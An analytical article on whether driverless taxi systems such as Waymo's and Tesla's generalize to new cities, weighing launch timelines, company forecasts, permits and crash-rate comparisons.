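# Do self-driving systems hold up in new cities? What the record says about claims of general competence in AI

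## What does it mean for a driving system to generalize, and why does a new city test it?

A self-driving system is the hardware and software that senses the road and controls a vehicle's steering, braking and speed without human input. Several companies now use such systems to run taxi services. The best known is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its driverless taxis served 14 cities by September 2026, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). Waymo built its safety record in a few of those cities before opening in the others. Whether its system can drive as safely in the newer cities is a question of generalization, the machine-learning term for how well a trained model handles cases that its training data did not contain.

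### The parts of a driverless taxi

Waymo's cars carry three kinds of sensor. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, gives the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings. Cameras detect color and lettering, as on traffic lights and street signs, and radar tracks speed and works in heavy rain, fog and dust. The car also carries a high-definition map of its streets. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the software treats this map as one more input, a kind of memory, which frees the onboard computer to process whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

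The driving policy is the learned part of the system, which turns sensor data into steering, braking and speed. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one neural network combines the sensor data to identify objects and their positions. A slower network, trained with Google's Gemini model, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. Both feed a third component that predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. A separate layer of software checks the path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it.

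Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are instead developing "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, and Tesla uses only cameras, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet its safety bar, though Waymo has the longest head start and stands to benefit from that judgment. The choice of design affects generalization because the more of a city's peculiarities a company records in a map, the fewer the driving policy has to work out on arrival. Without such a map, the policy has to work out all of them.

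When a driverless vehicle requests help, human staff can advise it from a distance, which is called remote assistance. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes a remote assistant, who supplies information or advice, from a remote driver, who steers and brakes in real time. Waymo uses only assistants, and its software can reject their advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles driving over four million miles a week. That is roughly one hour of staff time for every 340 miles. This limits the total time staff can spend helping the cars, but it doesn't show how often the cars get help, since a request may take seconds.

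Nobody outside the companies knows how often remote staff help the cars. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked seven companies, and all seven declined to answer. Tesla did disclose that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Driverless miles (miles with no human at the wheel, which Waymo calls rider-only miles) therefore include some on which a human helped. If the software has trouble in a new city, the first sign may well be an increase in requests for help, which the companies don't disclose.

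Finally, a system has operating limits, which are the areas, roads, speeds and weather in which it is approved to drive. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain. A company may keep its cars off freeways, inside a boundary, or parked during snow.

A self-driving car keeps its sensors and driving policy when it moves to a new city, but someone has to map the city and set the car's operating limits there.

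### Assistance and driverless service

Much confusion about how widely cars can "drive themselves" comes from mixing two kinds of product. The engineering body SAE grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the software handles speed and steering together, but the human must stay fully engaged throughout. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving, in which the system is designed to perform the entire task within its operating limits. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, applies the same division in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* and notes that millions of vehicles already have Level 2 systems. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" is also Level 2 when a customer uses it under constant supervision, which Markey's office points out it requires.

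A carmaker can sell a supervised system in every town at once because the person at the wheel corrects the software's mistakes. Wide availability is therefore weak evidence that the driving policy generalizes. Supervised miles without a crash do not prove it either, since a driver who brakes early may prevent the crash that would have revealed a failure. Waymo calls the step from driver assistance to driverless service a "false summit" for much this reason. The company has an interest in saying so, but the reasoning also applies to its own test cars that have a human at the wheel.

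### New scenes and new places

Developers usually measure generalization by training on part of their data and testing on the rest. Suppose a fleet records a thousand drives through Boston, and the developer trains on nine hundred and tests on the other hundred. The cars, pedestrians and light are different in the test drives, but the streets are the same. A model that has memorized a junction's layout can therefore do well on the test even if it can't handle a junction that wasn't in its training data.

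The remedy is a geographic split, which takes a dataset's training and test scenes from different places. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIMv1, the standard benchmark for end-to-end driving, lie within four meters of a training scene. They redivided the data to reduce this overlap to 0.2%, then compared models trained on each version using scenes that neither had trained on. The models trained on the original division did better only where one of their training drives had passed the same spot. The general problem is that good results on new scenes can be mistaken for good results in new places. These were research models planning on recorded scenes, so their scores don't predict how any company's taxis will perform.

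A taxi company can reasonably use high-definition maps to store details of the streets it serves. A passenger in Phoenix has no reason to care whether the car interpreted a junction on the spot or relied on the map. The difference matters when someone cites the car's record in Phoenix as evidence of how it would drive in Tampa.

### What changes between one city and another

Road layout changes most visibly. Roundabouts and drop-off zones are rare enough that Poh and colleagues had to make sure each part of their data split contained some. Signs and signals vary in design and placement.

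Traffic law also varies, sometimes slightly and sometimes a lot. New York City bans right turns on red unless a sign allows them, while most American cities allow them unless a sign forbids them. Singapore drives on the left, and *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that the planning error of a model trained only on Boston roughly doubled there.

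Weather can make a system fail on streets it otherwise handles. Waymo (2023) credited test drives in Miami's rain with enabling it to carry passengers in wet conditions in California and Phoenix. Road habits also vary between cities, such as how closely drivers follow, whether they let a merging car in, and where pedestrians cross. A driving policy has to predict what everyone nearby will do next, so unfamiliar habits can make its predictions wrong even on a street with a familiar layout.

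These differences need different remedies. A company can put a junction's layout and most of its rules into a map before it carries any passengers, but a map doesn't record how people merge. Driving in snow depends on sensors and training data, though a company can also keep its cars off the road when it snows.

Driving systems also meet surprises in familiar cities. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) recounts that a power cut in December 2025 put out traffic signals across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped in the road. In a new city, though, many conditions change together, on a known date and in public view. Regulators already treat driving experience as only partly transferable. California's new framework lets a company count up to 400,000 test miles from other jurisdictions, apparently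 for heavy trucks, if the operating conditions there were comparable, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*.

### Three claims in one word

When a company calls its system general, it could mean any of three things.

- **The zero-shot claim.** The same software works in a new city with no preparation for that city. Researchers call this zero-shot transfer when a model goes to work in a city from which it has had no training data.
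- **The preparation claim.** The system works in a new city after local preparation, which covers everything a company does for one city before launch: mapping, data collection, retraining, simulation and restrictions on where and when the cars drive.
- **The cost claim.** The company can repeat the launch, and each repetition takes less time and money than the one before.

The preparation claim can be true even if the zero-shot claim is false, and the preparation claim is the one that matters to passengers. The cost claim is partly about logistics. A company whose driving policy learned nothing that transfers to new cities could still get faster at mapping, hiring depot staff and dealing with city halls. And a policy that needed no local preparation might still be expensive to launch, because the company would have to pay for cars and depots.

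Waymo's own wording shows how easily the three are confused. In November 2025 it began driverless operation in Miami and announced that it would do the same in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. *Safe, Routine, Ready*, the company's announcement, credited both a "generalizable Driver" (Waymo's name for its whole automated system) and an "operational playbook" in a single sentence. According to the announcement, Waymo compares the system's driving in each new city with a proven baseline, looks for local characteristics, and refines the software for them "as needed". The company said these refinements are becoming fewer with every city.

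Taken as a whole, that statement combines the preparation claim with the cost claim. A company cannot compare its driving in Houston with a baseline until it has driven there, and Waymo is open about using high-definition maps so that it can offer driverless rides from the first trip. Only the word "generalizable" suggests the zero-shot claim, and even that can mean that a company is able to extend the system, which is a much weaker claim than that the system is already general.

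The announcement gives no count of the refinements made "as needed" in any city, and it names no city where the comparison turned up nothing to refine. Such a city would be real evidence for something close to the zero-shot claim, because the learned part of the system would have carried over unchanged. That evidence would apply only to the driving policy, and only with the map in place.

Waymo has made this claim for years, with growing confidence. Waymo (2022) wrote of applying lessons from one city to the next without overfitting to a single territory (learning the training cases too closely). In 2023 the company expected that it would "eventually" encounter fewer situations it had to teach the system to handle, and by late 2025 it was stating this as fact. In February 2026 it again called its technology "generalizable". CleanTechnica's *Waymo Opens Up Service in Orlando, Dallas, Houston,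 & San Antonio* (2026) took this as a reply to Tesla, whose supporters had long said that Tesla's system could drive anywhere while Waymo's was tailored to each city.

The company can fairly claim that skill transfers between cities. It sends refinements to the whole fleet in regular software releases, so what it learned from Miami's rain reached Phoenix. But a system can handle a wide range of conditions because it has encountered most of them before, which is different from being able to handle conditions it has never encountered. The two abilities look the same until the system drives in a city with conditions that are new to it.

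### The comparison one wants and the comparison one gets

Researchers could settle the zero-shot claim by freezing the software, choosing a city at random, sending the cars in with no preparation and counting the crashes. But nobody will run this experiment on public roads, and it would be illegal in California, where the DMV requires companies to test first under controlled conditions that simulate each set of operating limits they intend to use.

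That leaves natural experiments, in which events rather than a researcher change one factor while others stay roughly fixed. The opening of driverless services in one city after another could serve as one, but how well depends on how much else changes from city to city. Some notation helps show why.

Let the crash rate be the number of crashes of a stated kind per million miles driven, and write it as *R*(*c*, *v*, *p*), where *c* is the city, *v* the software version and *p* the local preparation, including the operating limits. Call the old city A and the new one B. The wanted comparison changes only the city:

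$$R(B, v_1, p_1) - R(A, v_1, p_1)$$

Here *p*₁ in city B means preparation of the same kind and extent as city A had. But a company opens city B later, with newer software and with preparation of its own, so the record supplies this instead:

$$R(B, v_2, p_2) - R(A, v_1, p_1)$$

Adding and subtracting the missing terms splits the observed difference into three steps:

$$[R(B, v_1, p_1) - R(A, v_1, p_1)] + [R(B, v_2, p_1) - R(B, v_1, p_1)] + [R(B, v_2, p_2) - R(B, v_2, p_1)]$$

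The first bracket is the effect of the city, the second is the effect of better software, and the third is the effect of different preparation. The public sees only their sum. Suppose the crash rate is 2.0 in city A and would have been 3.0 in city B with the same software and preparation. Newer software lowers the city B rate to 2.3, and more thorough preparation lowers it further to 1.8. An observer who compares 2.0 with 1.8 concludes that the move did no harm, even though the new city by itself raised the crash rate by 50%.

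The notation also separates the three claims. The zero-shot claim is about *R*(*B*, *v*, *p*) with no preparation *p*. Under the preparation claim, the company may use any *p*, as long as the resulting rate is low. The cost claim is about the price of the *p* needed to achieve that rate, and no crash record can confirm it. Retraining on data from city B is local preparation, but it reaches the car as a new software version, so even the company can't cleanly separate *v* from *p*.

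Some of this can be corrected. Comparing two cities in the same month, instead of each city's opening months, holds the software nearly constant if every car gets the same releases. The vehicles may still differ. In August 2026, Waymo's new Ojai van was open to all riders in only three cities (Washenko, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*, 2026). Streets also differ in how dangerous they are for any driver, so analysts compare the crash rate with a human benchmark, the estimated crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads in the same city.

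### What gets in the way

Companies choose their cities and have good reason to start where they expect to do well. Waymo said in 2022 that downtown Phoenix posed many of the same challenges as San Francisco. A launch date is also a poor guide to when the training data first included a city, because the software may have driven there before passengers could ride. Waymo had tested in Miami's rain by 2023, two years before its "new city" launch there, and by then had driven in dozens of cities.

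The software improves between launches. Waymo describes an ongoing cycle in which an automated critic flags poor driving, engineers turn the flagged events into training data, and the fleet receives a revised system. Preparation also differs between launches, and outsiders can rarely tell by how much.

Operating limits narrow the task a driving system has to handle. A service confined to a few dozen square miles of well-mapped streets in fair weather has shown only that it can drive there in those conditions, and a launch announced for Orlando covers less than the whole city. Companies can also expand these limits quickly. Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five areas, including Orlando, within about a week in October 2026, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026). Crash rates from before and after such an expansion describe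 different sets of roads. Since April 2026, California's regulator has also had the power to tighten a company's limits by area, road type or weather.

Most of these factors, including the choice of a favorable city, newer software and tight limits, should make the observed rate lower than the one the zero-shot claim is about. A good record after a launch is therefore modest evidence for that claim, while a bad record despite these advantages would be strong evidence against it.

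Uneven disclosure is a separate problem because it hides information needed for the comparison. The federal order requires companies to report certain crashes but not the miles they drove, so no one can calculate a crash rate from the federal files alone. Companies may also ask NHTSA not to publish the software version (*v*), whether the car was inside its operating limits (which are part of *p*), or the narrative of the crash.

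California has long required more. Until 2026, companies testing there had to report each disengagement, in which the automated system switches itself off or the safety driver switches it off, and a human takes over. According to the California State Assembly, the April 2026 rules replace those reports with ones on immobilized vehicles, hard braking, system failures and total miles. Anyone who compares testing in San Francisco before the change with testing in another Californian city after it will be counting different kinds of events.

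## How did driverless services spread from city to city, and did the companies' forecasts hold?

Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020 and took almost five years to add San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It carried its first public riders in ten more cities between January and September 2026.

Waymo opens a city in stages. Its cars first drive there with a human at the wheel, who helps map the streets and then supervises the software. Next, Waymo removes the driver and carries only its own employees. It then invites riders from a waiting list, and finally lets anyone book a ride. Removing the driver matters most for safety, because from that day everyone else on the road depends on the software. The later stages mostly add passengers and cars.

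A dash marks an unknown date, and "announced" means that Waymo said driverless trips would begin within weeks.

| City | Human at the wheel | Driverless, employees only | Invited riders | Open to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2016 | Oct 2017 | 2019 | Oct 2020 |
| San Francisco | by 2021 | Mar 2022 | late 2022 | Jun 2024 |
| Los Angeles | by 2022 | early 2023 | Oct 2023 | Nov 2024 |
| Austin | 2023 | Mar 2024 | — | Mar 2025, through Uber |
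| Atlanta | 2024 | — | — | Jun 2025, through Uber |
| Miami | by 2023 | Nov 2025 | Jan 2026 | Apr 2026 |
| Orlando | by mid-2025 | announced Nov 2025 | Feb 2026 | Apr 2026 |
| Nashville | — | — | Apr 2026 | Jun 2026 |
| Dallas | — | announced Nov 2025 | Feb 2026 | Aug 2026 |
| Houston | — | announced Nov 2025 | Feb 2026 | Aug 2026 |
| San Antonio | — | announced Nov 2025 | Feb 2026 | Oct 2026 |
| San Diego | Nov 2025 | announced Jul 2026 | Sep 2026 | Oct 2026 |
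| Tampa | — | announced Jul 2026 | Sep 2026 | Oct 2026 |
| Denver | Sep 2025 | announced Jul 2026 | Sep 2026 | not by late Oct 2026 |
| Las Vegas | Nov 2025 | Jul 2026 | Sep 2026 | not by late Oct 2026 |
| Detroit | Nov 2025 | Oct 2026 | not by Nov 2026 | not by Nov 2026 |

News reports often do not distinguish between the last two stages. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*, described the cars as available to the general public from September 14. Five weeks later, Waymo was still admitting riders there gradually, within a 24-square-mile service area.

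### How much faster did the launches become?

In Phoenix, three years passed between the first driverless trips and a service open to everyone. It took 27 months in San Francisco, until Waymo dropped its waiting list, as Hawkins reported in *Waymo ditches the waitlist and opens up its robotaxis to everyone*. It took about 20 months in Los Angeles and 12 in Austin.

The 2026 launches were much quicker. Waymo removed its safety drivers in Miami on November 18, 2025 (Wessling, 2025, *Waymo launching driverless robotaxis in 5 more cities*), and opened the service there to everyone 148 days later, on April 15, 2026. The same step took at most 98 days in San Diego and Tampa, counting from July 8, 2026, when Waymo said driverless trips would soon begin in both cities.

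San Antonio suggests that these numbers don't measure the software alone. Waymo announced driverless driving there on the same day as in Miami, and in February 2026 it invited the first riders in San Antonio, Dallas, Houston and Orlando (*Ready to Ride*, 2026). Orlando opened to everyone in April, Dallas and Houston in August, and San Antonio on October 14. San Antonio took 330 days to go from the driverless announcement to public opening, while Orlando took 148. Waymo sends its software releases to the whole fleet, so the two cities presumably had much the same driving policy throughout. The half-year difference came from something local, which could have been the streets, the weather (Waymo suspended some services after floods, which a later section covers), or the number of cars and staff the company chose to send.

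The speed-up also looks smaller when measured from the date Waymo announces a city. In Dallas, Waymo took 13 months from the announcement to open the service to everyone, according to the Colorado Sun (2026). San Diego took a little over 11 months. Nashville was the quickest, at nine months from the announcement, which Tech Brew (2025) reported in September 2025. In Denver, the first cars arrived on September 2, 2025, according to Axios' *Waymo's self-driving vehicles debut in Denver* (2025), and nearly 14 months later Waymo had still not announced a service open to everyone.

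Surprisingly, the stage that tests the driving, from the announcement to the first driverless trips, got longer. It took roughly five months in Dallas, eight in San Diego and Las Vegas, at least ten in Denver and eleven in Detroit. Waymo's time savings in San Diego came later, after the human had left the driver's seat.

Some of the extra months probably went into testing Waymo's newest vehicle, which arrived with its sixth-generation system in the cities that opened in September 2026. Las Vegas was the first city with a fleet made up mostly of these new Ojai vans. The intervals are also approximate, because Waymo had visited both San Diego and Las Vegas before it announced either. Even so, the figures don't fit the idea that the software needs less time to be ready for each new city.

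### What could have shortened the intervals?

Better transfer of the driving policy would shorten them. So would more money, and so would easier permits.

*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 and 4,000 by October, when it raised $5 billion of debt. Waymo plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. A company with more cars and depots can clear a waiting list sooner without any change in how the cars drive. Waymo carried nearly 150,000 people from its Dallas waiting list before it opened the service there to everyone, and WKMG's *Waymo expands driverless ride-hailing to all Orlando riders* (2026) gives a figure of more than 60,000 for Orlando. So the time between opening to invited riders and opening to everyone mainly depends on capacity, and much of the speed-up since San Francisco came from shortening that period.

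The effect of permits is harder to judge because the mix of states changed. Two of Waymo's first three cities were in California, which regulates driverless taxis closely, while most of the 2026 cities are in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions. But even within California, the time from driverless trips to an open service fell from 27 months in San Francisco to about 20 in Los Angeles and three in San Diego.

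Permit reviews did not shorten as much as the rollouts did. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where driverless cars may operate, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry paying passengers. Waymo applied to the CPUC for paid driverless service in San Francisco on December 12, 2022, according to the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144*, and received approval eight months later, in August 2023. The San Diego review took six and a half months. After approval, Waymo took another ten months to end its waiting list in San Francisco but only two in San Diego. It also tested in San Diego while the review was under way. Faster permits therefore explain little of the change within California. The remaining explanations are capacity, confidence and better software.

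One way to separate the effect of better software from other factors is to check whether unfamiliar cities take longer to open. When Waymo announced Las Vegas in November 2025, its *From the road* (2025) described the city's driving as "familiar—similar to cities where we already operate". The company said the same day that its system was adapting easily to San Diego. Detroit, where the cars must cope with regular snow and ice, has moved slowest of the three, which is roughly what one would expect if the system's skills carry over to cities similar to those where it already drives. But the pattern isn't clean, since Las Vegas, like Detroit, had not fully opened by late October, while San Diego and Tampa had.

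Requests for remote assistance would be a better test. Waymo declined to give Senator Markey's staff a figure, but California filings contain a partial one. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. The steady rate doesn't rule out a large increase in San Diego after service opened there, because the figures cover the whole state and the city had public riders for only the last month of the quarter.

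The launch dates support what the previous section called the cost claim, that a company can repeat a launch in less time. They also fit the preparation claim but are no evidence for the zero-shot claim, since Waymo prepared for months in every one of these cities before opening to the public. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) describes months of checking the system's performance on local streets.

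### Did a permit hold up San Diego?

San Diego is the clearest case of a regulator setting a launch date, although the delay it caused was probably shorter than it looks.

The DMV approved Waymo's robotaxis for almost all of Southern California on November 21, 2025, according to CBS News's *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo filed its request with the CPUC on January 28, 2026. The CPUC suspended the request until June 27 for "further staff review" and later extended the suspension to September 25, according to Electrek's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties* (2026). The CPUC approved the request on August 14, 198 days after Waymo filed it.

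Waymo's earlier expansions had been approved much faster. The CPUC took 42 days to decide a 2024 request (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0002*, 2024) and 54 days to decide another (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0003*, 2025). The 2026 request was broader, covering 18 counties and the new Ojai van. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) shows that Waymo had to supplement its passenger safety plan during the review.

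If the CPUC had again taken 54 days, Waymo would have had its approval in March. Waymo couldn't have used the approval right away, because it had not yet started driverless trips in San Diego. It didn't need the CPUC's approval for those trips. Engadget's *Waymo gets California DMV's approval to test robotaxis in more areas* quotes Waymo's announcement, after the DMV's decision in November, that it was "officially authorized to drive fully autonomously" in the new areas. But Waymo didn't announce driverless trips in San Diego until July. The first invited riders followed on September 1, less than three weeks after the CPUC's approval.

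A comparison with Tampa makes the permit look even less important. Florida requires no comparable approval, yet Waymo invited its first riders in Tampa and San Diego on the same day, and later opened both cities to everyone on the same day in October. Perhaps Waymo held Tampa back so the two cities could launch together. If it didn't, the permit delayed San Diego very little. The same approval also covered Sacramento, where Waymo had opened no service by late October, so Waymo clearly needed more than a permit.

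### Waymo's forecasts for named cities

On November 3, 2025, Waymo announced plans for San Diego, Las Vegas and Detroit. It said it would serve San Diego "next year" and did, though about two months later than the mid-2026 forecast that Engadget reported. It said it would start in Las Vegas "next summer" and took its first invited riders there on September 14, 2026, about a week before summer ended.

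Waymo's own post about expanding to Detroit gave no opening date, as Wessling (2025) noted in *Waymo is bringing its robotaxis to Las Vegas, San Diego, and Detroit*. But a spokesperson told Levin (2025), in *Waymo Self-Driving Taxis Will Hit 12 U.S. Cities By 2026*, that the company intended to open to riders "in these cities" in 2026. Waymo began driverless testing in downtown Detroit in October 2026, as Kast and Grainer reported in *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (2026). It was still testing there in November, and WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) treated safe winter driving as something that both Waymo and Tesla had yet to prove. Unless Waymo opens to riders in Detroit by the end of December, the spokesperson's forecast will have failed.

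Waymo did better on the total number of cities. Levin calculated from its plans that it should serve at least 12 American cities by the end of 2026. It reached 14 on September 1 and 15 when it opened in Las Vegas. Washington, D.C., was on the list of 2026 launches but is not among the 15. It was also missing from the 11 cities that Quartz (2026) named as having Waymo service in July. When Waymo first announced its Washington plan in March 2025, it still needed the District to write rules for cars without a human at the wheel. Meanwhile, Waymo opened in Denver and Tampa, which were not among Levin's 12.

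In February 2026, Waymo said it would open its service to everyone in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando later that year. It had done so in all four cities eleven weeks before the year ended. Service in Denver also started in 2026, as Waymo had told Axios it would in *Waymo set for Denver launch in 2026* (2025).

This is a good record, and a rare one in an industry known for missing its dates. But the forecasts were fairly safe. Waymo usually made them when it was already driving in the city or about to start, and gave itself a window of several months to a year. It also decides what counts as a launch, so opening 24 square miles of Las Vegas to a few invited riders is enough to fulfil "beginning next summer".

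A service's operating limits can also tighten after launch. In April Waymo began offering highway trips in Miami. It halted freeway driving in the spring and resumed it at the end of July. According to Weaver (2026), *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*, the company suspended freeway rides in all its markets on November 18, after two incidents led California's regulators to intervene. This did not contradict any of the city forecasts, because none of them had specified which roads. It was a setback in the driving, but it affected Phoenix and San Francisco as much as Miami.

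### One million rides a week

Waymo's boldest forecast was one million trips a week by the end of 2026. Its co-CEO, Tekedra Mawakana, made the forecast at a technology conference in October 2025, according to DBusiness' *Waymo to Bring its Autonomous Vehicle Service to Metro Detroit in 2026*. In February she said that the company was on track.

The deadline is still a few weeks away, but Waymo will probably miss it. Hubbard estimates from state data that Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026, a record but only 8% above April's peak. If California stayed at that level, Waymo's other cities would have to provide about 643,000 rides a week to bring the total to one million. That is nearly twice as many as the Bay Area and Los Angeles combined.

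Fleet size is one obstacle to reaching a million rides a week. With the 4,000 cars it had in October, the company would need to average about 36 rides per car per day, or one every 40 minutes around the clock. Stumpf reported in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that the company hoped to have 8,000 cars by the end of the year. That would halve the average to a more plausible 18.

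Yet cars may not have been the main shortage, at least in California. In the third quarter, 47.9% of Waymo's miles there had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1% in the second. Hubbard suggests the fleet may have grown ahead of demand, or Waymo was moving cars to prepare new territory.

The driving also played some part. Rides fell from 315,000 a week in June to about 288,000 in July and August, while the freeways were closed to Waymo or only partly reopened, then rose 24% in September. The timing is consistent with the freeway pause causing the dip but doesn't prove it, and the suspension in November probably reduced rides too. Because these lost rides were mostly in San Francisco and Los Angeles, they count against the driving policy's reliability on freeways but don't show how well it adapts to a new city.

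### Cruise's expansion and halt

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in 2023 and had the more aggressive plan. It was already running driverless taxis in San Francisco, Phoenix and Austin. That year it announced services in Houston and Dallas and began testing in other cities, including Miami, Nashville, Charlotte and Seattle. General Motors expected Cruise to bring in $1 billion of revenue in 2025.

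Cruise's plan collapsed within a month. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The Cruise car's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car toward the curb, dragging her about 20 feet. On October 24 the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The agency judged the cars unsafe for public operation and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operation in every city. General Motors withdrew its funding in December 2024, and Cruise closed.

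The Cruise case is much weaker evidence about transfer to new cities than about the danger of growing too fast, which is the lesson many people drew from it. The error that doomed the company happened in San Francisco, where it had the most driverless experience, and in a situation so rare that local knowledge would hardly have helped. If anything, the case counts against inferring general competence from a long record in one place, because Cruise's record in San Francisco had not shown that its system could handle even that city. Cruise stopped before anyone could learn how well its software would have done in Houston or Miami.

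### Tesla's forecasts and its 10 million miles

Tesla started carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with 10 to 12 cars and a company employee in each. Its forecasts were much larger than Waymo's. On a July 23 earnings call, chief executive Elon Musk predicted that the service would probably reach half the US population by the end of the year, if regulators agreed. In October he lowered this to eight to ten metropolitan areas. He also expected to remove the employees from cars in large parts of Austin by year's end.

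In November, Levin found Tesla operating in two markets, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with safety monitors in both. Tesla was in the same two markets at the end of the year. The July forecast therefore failed by a wide margin, and the October forecast also failed, even though it covered only ten weeks.

Regulation explains part of this, since Tesla had no permit to carry passengers without a driver in California. But Texas placed few restrictions on driverless cars, and Tesla still kept its monitors in Austin. Most likely, Tesla did not yet trust the system to drive alone often enough, even in its first city.

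Tesla's supporters claim that its system can drive anywhere. If it could do so reliably enough for driverless service, Tesla should have been able to expand across Texas and Florida about as fast as it could supply cars, but it expanded more slowly. The launch record can't rule out that the system drives equally well from town to town but isn't reliable enough to go without a human in any of them.

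Tesla began running robotaxis without human supervision in 2026. In July it reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", according to Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. In early September it began carrying passengers in limited areas of Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. The federal safety regulator started looking into the vehicle a day later. Federal standards generally require such controls, and Tesla had announced no exemption, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*.

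As of December 5, 2026, Austin and Dallas are the only cities where Tesla certainly carries passengers with no employee able to take the wheel, because only they have Cybercabs in service. Most of Tesla's other taxis are ordinary Model Y cars, which can run with or without a human monitor. Miami is due to get Cybercabs on December 10, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Tesla also tests Cybercabs around Detroit, according to WJR's *Tesla Cybercabs Join Waymo in Detroit’s Robotaxi Race* (2026), but they carry no public riders there.

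On December 2 Tesla announced that its taxis had driven more than 10 million "autonomous" miles, a figure that is hard to interpret. It covers the Model Y and Cybercab taxis, so it excludes the much larger mileage of customers using Full Self-Driving in their own cars. Tesla did not say whether the total includes supervised rides or testing before paid service began. Even a claim that nobody was at the wheel would be ambiguous, because in Austin the monitor at first sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car from there.

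Going by July's figure, for all 10 million miles to be unsupervised, Tesla would have had to drive about 9.6 million of them in the 19 weeks after the July announcement. That is roughly 500,000 a week, which is more than all the unsupervised miles it had driven up to July. This is possible, since the fleet has grown to over 1,300 vehicles, by the crowd-sourced count that Kothari cites, and each would need to drive only about 56 miles a day. But nearly the whole fleet would have had to run without monitors for most of that time, which Tesla has not claimed.

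Kothari observes that Tesla reached 10 million miles much faster than Waymo, which took ten years. But Waymo drove most of its first 10 million miles during early development, with people at the wheel, and we can't interpret the comparison without knowing what kinds of miles Tesla's total includes. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven more than 270 million driverless miles.

### Zoox and Motional

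Two smaller companies have expanded less. One of them, Amazon's Zoox, opened a free service on and near the Las Vegas Strip in September 2025, using vehicles without steering wheels. Zoox said it would charge for rides later, but it had not started when Levin wrote that November.

Motional, which belongs to Hyundai, began offering supervised rides through Uber in Las Vegas in March 2026. Its chief executive, Major (2026), promised to remove the human supervisor later that year. Motional had done so by December 2, according to *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Broderick, 2026). Like most of Waymo's successful forecasts, this one covered less than a year, and it concerned a city where Motional had been giving rides for years.

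### Did any forecast fail because the driving did not transfer?

The forecasts that came true mostly named a city where the company was already working. Those that ran late or failed tended to promise scale, such as a million rides a week or reaching half the population. Launching in one city takes a few dozen cars and a system that works on a chosen set of streets. Operating at scale also takes a large fleet, willing customers and friendly regulators in many places at once, and the forecast fails if any one of these is missing.

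None of the failures is a clear case of software that drove well in one city and badly in the next. Cruise failed in its home city, and Tesla's 2025 forecasts failed before it had removed the human supervisor from its cars in its first city. Washington had no rules for driverless cars when Waymo planned its service there. The best candidate is Detroit, because driving in Phoenix and Los Angeles could not have prepared Waymo for snow and ice. Waymo had already tested in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, and in its Detroit announcement it reported great strides in heavier snow but gave no date for carrying riders.

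This absence of failures doesn't support a strong conclusion, because the companies choose when to launch and rarely explain a postponement. If Waymo's cars had struggled in San Antonio in the spring of 2026, the company could have kept the waiting list in place until it fixed the problem. Outsiders would have seen only what they did see, which was a city that opened in October instead of April. But San Antonio may also have opened later just because other cities got their cars first.

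Denver is a fairer test because Waymo has already committed itself there. It opened the service to the public on September 1, after some trouble with roadworks on Colfax Avenue that Axios' *Waymo officially launches in Denver on Tuesday* (2026) describes. The service now faces its first winter with paying passengers. If the cars keep running through the snow, that will be better evidence of transfer than any launch date so far. But Waymo's forecast for Denver will count as a success even if the company parks the cars whenever it snows.

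## What is done locally before a driverless service opens?

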